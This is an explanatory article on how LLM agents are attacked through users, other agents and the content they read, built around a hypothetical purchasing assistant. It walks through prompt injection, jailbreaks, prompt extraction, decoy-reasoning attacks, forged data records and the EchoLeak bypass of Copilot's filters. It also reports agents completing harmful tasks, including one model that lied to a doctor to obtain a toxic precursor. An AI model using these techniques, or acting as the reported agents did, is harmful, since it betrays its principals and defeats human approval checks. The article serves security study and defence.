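# Attack surfaces of LLM agents: users, other agents and the environment

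## How an LLM agent works and where outsiders can reach it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what text should follow. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop. It reads inputs, decides on a next step and acts through tools such as a web browser, a mail account or a command line, often with a memory that outlasts the conversation. An agent's attack surface is every point where someone without full authority over it can influence what it does or extract something from it. The worst result of an attack on a chatbot is usually bad text, but an attack on an agent can do more damage because the agent can operate machines and alter databases. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with plain language models on seven measures, from autonomy to collaboration, and rates agents worse only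 on security.

Suppose a furniture maker with sixty employees runs a purchasing assistant. When an employee types that the workshop needs wood glue, the assistant finds a supplier, agrees on a price, pays, and files the receipt. It has its own mailbox, a browser, a long-term memory of suppliers and past orders, and a payment tool that can pay invoices of up to $2,000 without approval. It also has a link to the sales agent of the firm's main supplier. The tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting agents to tools and data. The link to the supplier uses Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025 so that agents could find one another and delegate tasks.

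### The agent loop

The assistant combines a model with ordinary software, called the harness, which prepares the model's input and carries out the actions specified in its output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sequence of steps for Codex, OpenAI's software agent, and a purchasing assistant would work in much the same way.

The harness first assembles a prompt. This includes the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever runs the agent, such as to buy only from approved suppliers and never reveal the budget. It also includes the tool definitions, which give each tool's name, description in plain English and parameters. The employee's request for glue comes after these. Some tool definitions come from other companies' MCP servers, so the prompt contains third-party text before the employee types anything. These servers can also change their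 lists of tools during a conversation.

Many agents then retrieve passages relevant to the request from a memory store or a collection of documents and add them to the prompt. For the glue order, the agent might retrieve a note from March that one supplier delivers late.

Next, the harness turns the whole prompt into tokens, integers that each represent a word or part of a word, and the model generates more tokens in reply. The reply is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as opening a supplier's price page. The model cannot run the call itself, so the harness runs it with whatever passwords and permissions the agent holds, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. An agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times before it answers.

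Each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A sentence from a web page read at step 3 is therefore still in the prompt at step 40, when the model decides about a payment. When a conversation grows too long, Codex compacts it into a shorter replacement. An early version had the model write a summary and continued from it, so an outsider's claim could reappear in the model's own words.

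The agent may also write to memory while it works. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of memory: the active context, a store that lasts for one session, a long-term store, and learned patterns of tool use. If the purchasing assistant saves the price and delivery date of the glue in its long-term store, it will retrieve them as background in some later session.

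### Instructions and data in one stream

Nothing in this loop reliably separates instructions from information. The system prompt, the employee's request, a stranger's email and a web page all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call it "instruction boundary collapse" when the model treats information as an instruction to carry out. Prompt injection deliberately exploits this weakness. It is direct when a user types the overriding instructions, and indirect when someone plants them in content that the agent reads while working for someone else.

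Databases have a similar problem. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a command written in the database language SQL, the visitor can run their own SQL by typing it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent, because they only ever predict the next token. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it, the model has no separate input for data that would keep it from treating the line as an instruction. On this view, prompt injection may never be completely preventable.

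Model makers use special markers to divide a chat model's input into roles such as system, user and tool, and they train the model to follow user text but treat tool text only as information. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how strongly these markers affect the role a model assigns to text. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained simple classifiers to identify each token's role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the markers' effect on that activity. The researchers then took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' words as tool output. If the markers determined the role the model assigned, the classifiers should have identified the words as tool text. Across four models, they still rated the words 76 to 88 percent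 likely to be user text, and never more than 20 percent likely to be tool text.

The same measure predicted how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send away a private file, the success rate was 2 percent when the planted command registered least as user text and 70 percent when it registered most. The classifiers ran on models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may distinguish between sources of text better. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, a plain command hidden in a web page worked at most 2 percent of the time on all but one model. Success rose to between 56 and 70 percent when the page also imitated the model's own reasoning, which suggests that the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks but not to track where text comes from.

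Role markers still have some influence on the model. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) studied forged role markers inside tool output. The server can pass a forged marker to the model either as the reserved token that marks genuine turns or as ordinary word fragments that spell the same characters. On three of four families of open models, using fragments instead of the reserved token cut the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points, so the token carries real authority in those models. On Qwen3-8B the cut was only 8 points, because that model recognised the forged turn from its wording. The boundary that the markers create is therefore a learned tendency whose strength varies between models. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good engineering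 practice that creates no hard security boundary.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that someone tricks it into using authority that they themselves lack. Xu and colleagues trace the problem to a 1988 paper by Hardy. A stranger who emails an invoice to the furniture maker has no access to its bank account, but the assistant that reads the email does.

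David C argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should expect attackers to trick it sometimes and limit the damage. To estimate the worst case, designers should ask what an attacker could do with the agent's tools. With the purchasing assistant's tools, an attacker could pay out $2,000 at a time and write to anyone in the firm's name. Least privilege, the principle that a program should hold no more authority than its task needs, is appealing because it limits what such an attacker could do.

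David C also relays a stricter rule from an exchange between the developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model's privileges should drop to those of a party while it processes that party's text. The assistant would lose its payment tool whenever it opened mail from outside, even if the mail was an invoice. The rule therefore prevents an agent from reading strangers' text and acting with its owner's authority in the same task, which is much of what makes agents useful.

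Even if an agent could perfectly separate instructions from data, false data could still mislead it. Xu and colleagues treat untrusted observations as a separate root cause. A false price or fake review contains no instructions, but a shopping assistant that reasons correctly from it can still buy the wrong product.

### Whose instructions count

Saying that the assistant was tricked assumes a view of whom it should obey. The parties whose instructions an agent should follow are its principals, and their ranking is the principal hierarchy. Chu gives the typical order as developer, operator, user, environment. For the purchasing assistant, the developer is the AI company that trained the model, the operator is the furniture maker's IT department, which wrote the system prompt, and the users are the employees. The environment is everything the agent reads or acts on that is neither its user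 nor another agent, including web pages, files, emails, databases and tools. It ranks last and, strictly speaking, is not a principal.

The companies' own documents follow this scheme in different words. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* names as principals Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its programming interface, and end users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls operators "developers" and places tool messages and quoted text at the lowest level, labelled "No Authority". A principal may, however, delegate authority to such text. An employee who writes "follow the ordering steps in the attached PDF" gives the PDF some of her authority, and the model has to judge how far that authority extends when page four contains a request for the firm's bank details.

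These rankings describe intended behaviour. In a common failure that Chu calls principal trust inversion, an agent treats the environment, its least trusted source, as authoritative. Models do not reliably identify even system text, which ranks highest. Ye and colleagues found that the later a token appeared in the prompt, the less it registered as system text, and that adding system markers made no difference.

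Other agents don't fit well into the ranking. Chu allows a peer agent only the trust that goes with its role. Chu also adds supply-chain actors, such as the makers of model files or tool packages, and says designers should not trust them by default.

### Describing an attacker

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties with different authority and should be checked. The purchasing assistant has one wherever outside text comes in or an action goes out. The checks can be uneven. In Codex, Bolin explains, the sandbox that restricts file and network access covers only the built-in command-line tool, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

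Security traditionally has three goals: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality fails if the assistant tells a seller the firm's budget. Integrity fails if it pays the wrong account or records a false price. Availability fails if a flood of messages stops it from ordering anything. Chu considers integrity the main concern in every part of an agent, because the harm is mostly actions the user did not intend. Chu considers attacks on availability rare.

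Chu's threat model has four dimensions: which of these the attacker is after, and the attacker's position, knowledge and persistence. The stranger with the invoice is external and can only put text where the assistant will read it. An employee who wants to get round the spending limit is a semi-trusted principal, and someone who tampers with the payment tool before the firm installs it holds a supply-chain position. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, a grey-box attacker knows the design but not the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), and a white-box attacker has full access. Grey-box knowledge can be easy to get. For example, OpenAI publishes the Codex harness and the instructions it gives each model. Persistence distinguishes a single attempt from a campaign that runs over many sessions.

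### Three interfaces

An interface is a boundary across which the agent exchanges information with someone or something else. Kong and colleagues divide an agent's communication into three classes: communication with the user, with other agents and with the environment. In their example, a user asks an agent to plan a trip to Beijing. The agent checks the weather online, delegates the hotel and tickets to other agents, and returns a plan. They use these classes because users, agents and environments have different abilities and create different weaknesses. For instance, nobody can control in advance what a user will type, which is a different problem from those created by a tool or another agent.

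The table applies the division to the purchasing assistant. The system prompt and the memory belong to the agent, so they have their own category.

| Where | What the assistant reads | Who controls it | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Requests and approvals | Employees, or anyone using an employee's account | Report, recommend, ask for approval |
| Other agent | Offers and replies from the supplier's sales agent | The supplier, or anyone who has taken over its agent | Share requirements, negotiate, order |
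| Environment: mailbox | Messages and attachments | Anyone who has the address | Send mail in the firm's name |
| Environment: browser | Web pages, including reviews | Site owners, and the public where a site accepts posts | Open pages, fill in forms |
| Environment: payment tool | The tool's description, confirmations and errors | The tool's maker and whoever hosts it | Pay up to $2,000 without approval |
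| Inside the agent: system prompt | Standing rules | The IT department | Follow the rules |
| Inside the agent: long-term memory | Notes from earlier sessions | The assistant, drawing on every source above | Add and retrieve notes |

The memory row is awkward because the assistant wrote every note, but the facts in a note may have come from an employee, a supplier or an anonymous reviewer. Unless the harness records the source, that information is not available in later sessions.

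An agent can both suffer and cause harm through each interface. Kong and colleagues separate the risks that malicious users pose to an uncompromised agent from those that a compromised agent poses to its users. They likewise separate the risks an agent faces from its environment from those it poses to it. When two agents interact, either may be the attacker. A purchasing assistant controlled by a stranger could tell an employee that a fraudulent seller is on the approved list. It could also send the supplier's agent orders that nobody at the firm wants, which the supplier would see only as messages from a regular customer.

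## Attacks between the user and the agent

An employee who wants a purchasing assistant to break a rule can ask it directly. Because developers train models to follow users' instructions, an attacker at this interface only needs wording that gets past the limits the operator and the developer have set, without planting a web page or a rogue tool.

### Overriding instructions and safety training

In the crudest direct prompt injection, an employee tells the model to ignore everything above. A subtler approach is to claim that the finance director has lifted the spending limit for today. If the model acts on this claim, the employee gets a purchase that the operator had forbidden. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that direct injection succeeded 76 percent of the time against an agent that had no added safety steps and was built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

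A jailbreak is a prompt that defeats a model's safety training, so it attacks limits set by the developer. An employee might use one to make the assistant buy something illegal. Kong and colleagues class jailbreaks as an aggressive form of prompt injection and list techniques such as role-play, obscure wording and reasoning spread over several turns. In a role-play, the user might ask for the harmful material as part of a story. Models learn to refuse from examples in safety training, so a request unlike those examples may get through. Attackers who have a model's weights can also use a program to find a string of tokens, often meaningless to a person, that makes the model less likely to refuse when they add it to a request.

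An attacker can also hide a harmful request in an image, either as written text or as pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Kong and colleagues describe an attack that alters only part of an image and gets the model to follow harmful instructions even though the typed message is harmless. Developers often train safety filters only on text, so the filters may miss a command in an image.

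Attackers can use sound in a similar way against agents that take spoken commands. They play synthesised speech, or a recording altered so that the speech recogniser detects a command in it. If the agent identifies its owner by voice, an imitation may be enough to unlock a door or approve a payment. Some of these attacks work without access to the recogniser's internals.

### Extracting prompts, structure and other customers' data

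A user can also try to extract information from the agent. A user who persuades the purchasing assistant to repeat its system prompt learns the budget and the approved suppliers, and can word the next injection to fit the rules. Sometimes asking the model what instructions it received is enough.

Extraction is harder when an application consists of several agents in sequence, because the user sees only the last one's output. *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents MASLEAK, an attack modelled on computer worms that gets around this. The attacker sends a query containing a form for an agent's name, instructions and tools, a made-up entry as an example, and an instruction to copy the whole query into the output. Each agent adds its own entry and passes the query on, and the last one returns the collected entries to the attacker.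 Each agent also records which agents it received input from, so the attacker can work out how they are connected.

For any one agent, the chance of success is a product of three probabilities:

P(extraction) = P(the query reaches the agent) × P(the agent leaks) × P(the leak survives to the final output)

If each of the three steps worked 90 percent of the time, the attack would succeed about 73 percent of the time. Attacks designed for single agents only have to make the middle step more likely to succeed, and they do poorly against a chain of agents.

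Wang and colleagues tested MASLEAK on 810 synthetic applications of three to six agents each. They report average success rates of 87 percent in extracting system prompts and task instructions and 92 percent in extracting the system's architecture. The 87 percent figure gives credit for text that is close in meaning to the original. Average scores were lower, but above 0.6, on a stricter measure that requires the exact wording. The attack also worked on applications built with the commercial platforms Coze and CrewAI. An attacker with this information can clone a product that took its developer months to tune. The tests used models from 2024, and current ones may resist the attack better.

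In a service with many customers, an attacker may be able to extract other customers' data as well as the operator's secrets. Suppose the furniture maker's supplier lets customers chat with its sales agent, and the agent uses one database login for every account. A competitor could ask what the furniture maker pays for glue. If the only safeguard is a line in the system prompt, a successful injection reveals the price. The supplier can prevent this by having the harness restrict each database query to the customer who is signed in, since no wording can then widen the agent's access. Ordinary bugs can also expose one user's data to another without any prompt injection. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz et al., 2025) cites a flaw in open-source software used by ChatGPT that leaked active users' names, email addresses and payment details.

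### Making the model reason needlessly

Many recent models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and model providers charge for the tokens it uses. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) exploits this by inserting a decoy puzzle into the text a model reads, along with a pretext for solving it. The model works through the puzzle and then answers the user's question correctly, so the user notices nothing except perhaps a delay.

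In one example, a user asks what year the first human landed on Mars. The model normally uses 384 reasoning tokens before it replies that nobody has. With a decoy in the accompanying article, it used 10,624 and gave the same answer. At the $270 per million output tokens that Kumar and colleagues quote for GPT-5.5 Pro, the cost would rise from about 10 cents to $2.87. The attack increased reasoning 13-fold on one set of factual questions and 46-fold on another.

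Easier problems can be better decoys than harder ones. Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that puzzles with many small, checkable steps lead a model to keep verifying its work and backtracking, whereas a model that cannot check its steps is less likely to continue.

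Kong and colleagues list OverThink among attacks by malicious users, but Kumar and colleagues describe it as indirect injection, because the attacker plants the decoy in a page or file and someone else asks the question. A malicious user could also paste in a decoy. On a flat-rate subscription, the operator would pay for the extra tokens, although it could trace them to the user's account and cap that account's usage.

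### When a failed refusal becomes an action

A chatbot that fails to refuse a harmful request gives the user text to act on, but an agent may carry out the request itself. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) is an early test of this. It has 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment, expanded to 440 by removing details or adding hints. One task asks the agent to find a passport forger on the dark web and email an order, so the agent has to search, open a page and send the message. The tools are simulated and affect nothing outside the test. The harm score gives partial credit for completed steps, so a model that agrees to a task but does it badly scores low.

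Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1 percent of the harmful requests, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2 percent. A single jailbreak template, written for chatbots and lightly adapted, cut Claude's refusal rate to 16.7 percent and raised its harm score from 13.5 to 68.7 percent. On the tasks it did not refuse, the jailbroken model scored 81.9 percent, almost the same as on harmless versions of the tasks, so the jailbreak had not made it less competent.

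These models are now old, but later work has found that giving a model tools can itself weaken refusal. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on the same AgentHarm requests, first in plain conversation and then with tools and an instruction to act. Refusal rates fell on every model, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1 percent of requests in conversation but only 9.6 percent with tools and the instruction to act. Just listing the tools lowered refusal on all eight models, even when the researchers told them to reply in conversation.

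The models still recognised harm when tools were present. Rodríguez and colleagues could read a request's harmfulness from the models' internal activity, but the models refused only when that measure was much higher than in conversation. The researchers' searches for token strings that would break the remaining refusals also succeeded more often and in fewer steps than in conversation.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found a similar drop in refusals in models that handle images, but offers a different explanation: as tool results accumulate, the original request becomes less prominent and the model focuses on reporting the results. Repeating the request and image just before the final answer restored some of the lost refusals. This explanation may account for failures late in a task, but probably not for why listing the tools has an effect.

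Tests with simulated tools don't show whether an agent could finish such tasks in real applications. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that operate a phone by reading its screen and tapping. They based the tasks on real violations of Chinese regulations and gave them as plain instructions, with no jailbreak. Five agents each attempted 50 tasks on a physical phone with live apps, while a reviewer blocked final harmful actions such as posting an abusive comment.

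| Model behind the agent | Refused | Completed | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-medium | 76% | 6% | 204 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 20% | 78% | 272 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 14% | 86% | 320 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0% | 78% | 58 |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 0% | 96% | 89 |

GUI-Owl, which runs on a single consumer graphics card, was faster than a person doing the same tasks by hand, who took 78 seconds on average. In a separate run, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a medical history, got a prescription from an online doctor, and ordered and paid for a precursor of a highly toxic substance.

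Most of the commercial models refused abuse more readily than fraud, perhaps because an insult is visible in the request while a scam can look like an ordinary message. Sun and colleagues also found that GUI-Owl identified 68.8 percent of the harmful requests when asked to judge them but refused none when asked to carry them out. They link this gap to weaker activity in safety-related neurons during agent tasks. Rodríguez and colleagues give a different account, in which the model still recognises harm but its threshold for refusal rises.

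The weakness is at least partly fixable. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* reports that agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-5 went from never refusing harmful tasks to refusing over 90 percent once they had a separate safety-reasoning step and could choose refusal as an action. They still completed 93 and 99 percent of harmless tasks. The initial refusal rate of zero is probably partly due to the test set-up, because GPT-4o refused 48.9 percent of requests in the original AgentHarm tests. Newer models have also improved, at least in their developers' own tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in its coding agent much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, though it also refuses more legitimate ones.

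### The user as carrier

An honest user can also deliver someone else's attack. An employee might paste a supplier's email into the chat and ask the assistant to deal with it. If the email contains an instruction to pay a new account, that instruction arrives in the employee's message, so the harness marks it as user text even though someone else wrote it.

An instruction in a pasted email comes from an outsider, as in an indirect prompt injection, but reaches the model by the same route as a direct one. A filter that inspects only web pages and tool results would miss it. The model can't ignore all pasted instructions either, because the employee may want it to follow some of them. "Deal with this" could mean paying the invoice or checking whether it is genuine.

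Uploaded files cause the same difficulty, and people often upload files they have not read. Kumar and colleagues hid decoy puzzles in skill files, which are written instructions that users add to a coding agent to teach it a task. The poisoned files increased reasoning by up to 12.7 times. A developer who installs such a file has asked the agent to follow it, so the attack has the user's authority, which a web page would lack. A screenshot can also contain hidden commands, which the person who took it may be unable to see.

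### When the agent harms its user

A compromised agent can use the information it holds about its user against them. Kong and colleagues point out that agents collect data from normally separate sources, such as email, calendars, cloud storage and social media. An attacker who controls the agent therefore gets a combined profile instead of the records from a single account. The agent can also infer things the user never stated, such as an illness or a political view, from months of ordinary requests.

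The profile makes other attacks more convincing. An agent that has read an employee's mail can imitate her style and ask a colleague to transfer money. It can also mislead the employee by slanting its recommendations over many conversations or slipping an error into a financial forecast. Kong and colleagues mostly present these as possibilities, but the phone tests give some evidence that agents have the necessary skills. In one case, GPT-5.4-medium used a target's profile and posting history to write and send a tailored scam message for a user who wanted the scam. An attacker who took over an agent could use the same ability against its user, with far more personal material to work from.

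Operators often try to contain such harm by requiring a person to approve risky actions, but this only works if the approval request is accurate. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives the example of a button labelled "Update customer record" that directly changes a production database. A label like this can mislead even when nobody has tampered with the agent. If a compromised model writes the description, it can describe a payment to a thief as a routine supplier invoice. It is safer for the harness to build the approval screen from the actual tool call, showing the payee, account number and amount, although the approver still has to know which account number is right.

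The user also has to read the approval request. Approval fatigue sets in when people get so many requests that they start accepting them without looking. Nguyen and colleagues argue that multi-agent systems make this worse because each agent can send its own request for the same job. They also argue that attackers can time a dangerous action for a busy period, and they warn about requests that are approved automatically if nobody responds. With a two-hour limit, a request sent on Friday evening would take effect before anyone saw it on Monday.

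Nguyen and colleagues do not measure how often any of this happens. They had a generative AI model propose about 1,700 threats, which an expert then reviewed, so their work is better evidence that approval fatigue is plausible than that it is common. In the phone tests, which give a sense of the workload, a reviewer had to approve every action in 250 runs of up to 30 steps each, or as many as 7,500 decisions. Those reviewers knew that every task was harmful and were looking for the moment to intervene, whereas an employee approving her fortieth order of the week expects it to be fine.

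The furniture maker's $2,000 limit is a compromise between these risks. If the firm lowered it to $50, employees would see almost every payment and might stop checking them. At $2,000, they see few enough to read each one properly, but a hijacked assistant can make payments below that limit without approval.

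## Attacks through content the agent reads

Indirect prompt injection works through the web pages, emails and attachments that an agent reads, so an outsider can try to make the furniture maker's purchasing assistant pay a false invoice without having a login at the company. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues gave an early account of the attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Reddy and Gujral credit them in *EchoLeak* (2025) with showing that hidden text on a web page could make a chatbot override its own rules.

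### From planted text to harmful action

The attack has five steps and can fail at any of them. First, the attacker plants the text, for example in a customer review of wood glue.

Next, the agent has to retrieve the attacker's text. The attacker can't make the assistant open a particular page, so a review of a popular glue is a better place to plant the text than an obscure blog. Retrieval is easier to arrange on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs, because many projects run agents that read every new report. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, found 43 attacks in GitHub reports and proposed code changes. Of these, 39 were in the opening text of a bug report, typically after a plausible description of a bug.

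The harness then copies the text into the prompt, and the format it uses affects how often the model follows an injected instruction. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) had 13 models summarise 100 web pages containing real injections. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9 percent of trials when given the page as plain text, but in only 1.1 percent when given it with the HTML markup. The markup can show that a passage was invisible to readers, and converting the page to plain text removes that clue. About a fifth of the HTML trials ended in errors because the pages were too long for some models, but that is too few to explain the whole gap.

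In the fourth step, diversion, the model treats the planted sentence as part of its job. In the last step, it takes a harmful action. Many attacks stop at diversion. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues) cites the WASP benchmark, in which simple injections partly diverted web agents in up to 86 percent of scenarios but achieved the attacker's full goal much less often. An agent may start on the attacker's task and then lack the right tool, make a mistake or return to its original work.

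### Text that only the agent sees

The source of a web page contains a lot of text that browsers never display, such as comments that programmers leave for one another in the HTML. An agent that receives the source sees this hidden text.

In July 2026 someone filed a bug report for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. On the website it looked like an ordinary complaint about a crash, but its source contained a hidden comment addressed to the agent that checks the project's reports for duplicates. The comment described an invented maintenance mode in which the agent should use its command-line tool to copy a secret access token to a place where a later step might publish it. Nakibly and Babo explain that the comment also specified an encoding that would stop GitHub from recognising the token and masking it in logs.

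Attackers can also hide text in the displayed part of a page by giving it the same colour as the background, shrinking it to one pixel, covering it with another element or moving it off the screen. Khodayari and colleagues found that colour and contrast tricks were the most common of these methods, with 2,397 cases. But about 70 percent of the 15,387 injections they collected were in places that browsers don't display. More than half were in HTTP headers, the information that a server sends ahead of the page.

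Franklin and colleagues describe more elaborate methods. An altered font can display different letters from the ones stored in the file. A server can also try to recognise visiting agents and send them a different page. This is hard to investigate because a person who opens the same address gets a harmless version.

Real attackers seem to prefer simple methods. Security researchers have written much about invisible Unicode characters, which can encode a message without showing anything on screen. Nakibly and Babo decoded all 1,797 such passages in the README files of two million GitHub projects. They found only one instruction aimed at an agent, which was to praise a particular contributor.

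### EchoLeak: from an email to a leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found a way to extract data from it by sending an employee one email, an attack they named EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack, including the safeguards it bypassed, from Aim Labs' disclosure.

The first safeguard was a classifier that looked for injected instructions. The researchers got past it by wording their email as a normal business request to its human recipient, asking for confidential project files. The classifier would have caught an email that opened by telling Copilot to ignore its instructions.

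The email then stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question that made the email seem relevant. Copilot retrieved it and placed it in the same prompt as the company's internal documents, so the model received a stranger's instructions along with the secrets they were meant to extract.

Copilot could not send email, so the researchers' instructions made it write the sensitive details into a web address on the attacker's server and include the address in its answer as a link. Microsoft's filter for removing external links recognised only the usual format, so the researchers used a variant that puts the address on a separate line at the end of the text. If the employee clicked the link, their browser would send the data to the attacker.

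The researchers presented the address as the location of an image so that the user wouldn't have to click it. Chat windows load images automatically, and a request for an image contains its full address, which here included the stolen data. A browser policy allowed images only from approved domains, but one of those domains, which belonged to Microsoft Teams, hosted a preview service that would fetch any address it received. The researchers routed the request through this service, so Microsoft's own infrastructure passed the data on.

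The email also included an instruction not to mention it in the answer, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. Reddy and Gujral call the attack zero-click because the employee didn't have to do anything unusual, although the employee did have to ask Copilot a question.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings on June 11. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. EchoLeak is good evidence that a widely used product was vulnerable, but Microsoft knew of no attacks on its customers.

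The same analysis describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to a user's Gmail. Hidden text in an email instructed the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a URL that included their contents. The agent ran on the provider's servers, so the request might not have appeared in any log kept by the victim's browser or employer. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

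### False data instead of instructions

Many defences against these attacks try to stop a model from obeying instructions in outside text. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works without such instructions. In agent data injection, an outsider writes text that imitates information the agent has good reason to trust.

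The mail system fills in an email's sender field, but the sender can write anything in the body. Suppose an attacker emails the furniture maker and includes in the body what looks like the record of a second email. This fake record names the finance director as the sender and confirms a supplier's new bank account. The model may read the single message as two separate emails. If it does, and an employee then tells the assistant to pay the supplier using the details the finance director confirmed, the assistant follows her request and pays the attacker.

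Choi and colleagues define the difference formally. Let I be the instructions in the prompt, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, which is always part of U. The sign ≈ means the model gives almost the same output in both cases.

Instruction injection: model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)

Agent data injection: model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

In the first case, the model treats the attacker's text as an instruction. In the second, it treats the text as trusted data, and its instructions stay the same. The second attack also differs from an ordinary lie. When a job applicant invents work experience in a CV, the data is false, but the model still reads it as the applicant's own claim.

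The attack relies on delimiters, the punctuation marks that separate fields. Conventional software follows exact rules about them. If a quotation mark appears inside an email's body, the mail tool marks it as ordinary text, and any program that reads the record treats it as such. A language model only estimates the structure, so an imitation delimiter does not have to be exact. Choi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, on JSON records. The fake data changed the model's answer in 41.8 percent of attempts, even though its quotation marks were correctly marked as text. When the researchers replaced those quotation marks with dollar signs, the attack still worked 38.8 percent of the time.

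The researchers also attacked products already in use. Web agents often give the model a simplified list of what is on a page, with a number for each button. An attacker can write a product review that imitates the entry for a "Read More" button but carries the number of the real "Buy Now" button. An agent summarising reviews then tries to click "Read More" and buys the product instead. This worked against Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and an agent called Nanobrowser. Claude in Chrome did ask the user to approve the click, but its message did not identify the button. The attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't easily predict.

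Two further attacks worked against the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, a developer asks the agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended. The attacker has posted a comment with a fake second comment inside it, which bears the maintainer's name and gives a malicious command as the fix. The agents asked for permission before running the command, but they said it came from the maintainer, so a developer would probably approve it.

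In the other attack, the developer asks the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it is safe. The description of the change contains a fake record of the agent having already fetched the code, with harmless code in place of the real code. The agent reviews the harmless code and merges the real, malicious code, which it has never read. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports from Choi and colleagues.

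The researchers built an agent on GPT-5.2 and ran it in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with email, banking and other tools, to see whether existing defences would help. With no added defences, 935 attacks that used planted instructions succeeded only 0.2 percent of the time, probably because OpenAI had trained the model to resist them. The 108 data injection attacks succeeded 49.1 percent of the time.

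Adding a classifier called Llama Prompt Guard 2 made no real difference. It detected 326 of the 935 instruction attacks but none of the 108 data attacks, which contain no suspicious instructions. Another type of guard checks whether the agent's actions fit the user's request. It fails on data attacks because the user did ask for a payment or a merge, and the agent is making one. The guard that Choi and colleagues tested allowed 94 of the 108 data attacks. It flagged the other 14 for a person to review, but gave the right reason for only one of them.

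Some designs use two models so that the one choosing the actions never reads outside text. A quarter of the attacks still succeeded against such a design, because the model that read the text extracted the false value and passed it on. Strictly tracking where each piece of data came from stopped every attack, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5 to 36.5 percent. Newer models may judge the structure of data better than GPT-5.2 did, but training a model to ignore instructions in outside text would not necessarily teach it that a sender's name in the body of an email is less reliable than one in the sender field.

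### Six classes of trap

False data and hidden instructions are two of many ways to mislead an agent through what it reads. Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term "agent traps" for online content designed to misdirect or exploit a visiting agent. They sort traps into six classes by the part of the agent, or of the system around it, that each targets.

| Class | Target | Example |
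|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Instructions in an HTML comment |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | A product page full of phrases such as "the industry-standard solution" |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False statements in a document collection that the agent searches |
| Behavioural control | Action | An email that makes the agent send out private data |
| Systemic | The dynamics between many agents | A fake headline that makes trading agents all sell at once |
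| Human-in-the-loop | The person overseeing the agent | A harmless-looking technical summary that a non-expert will approve |

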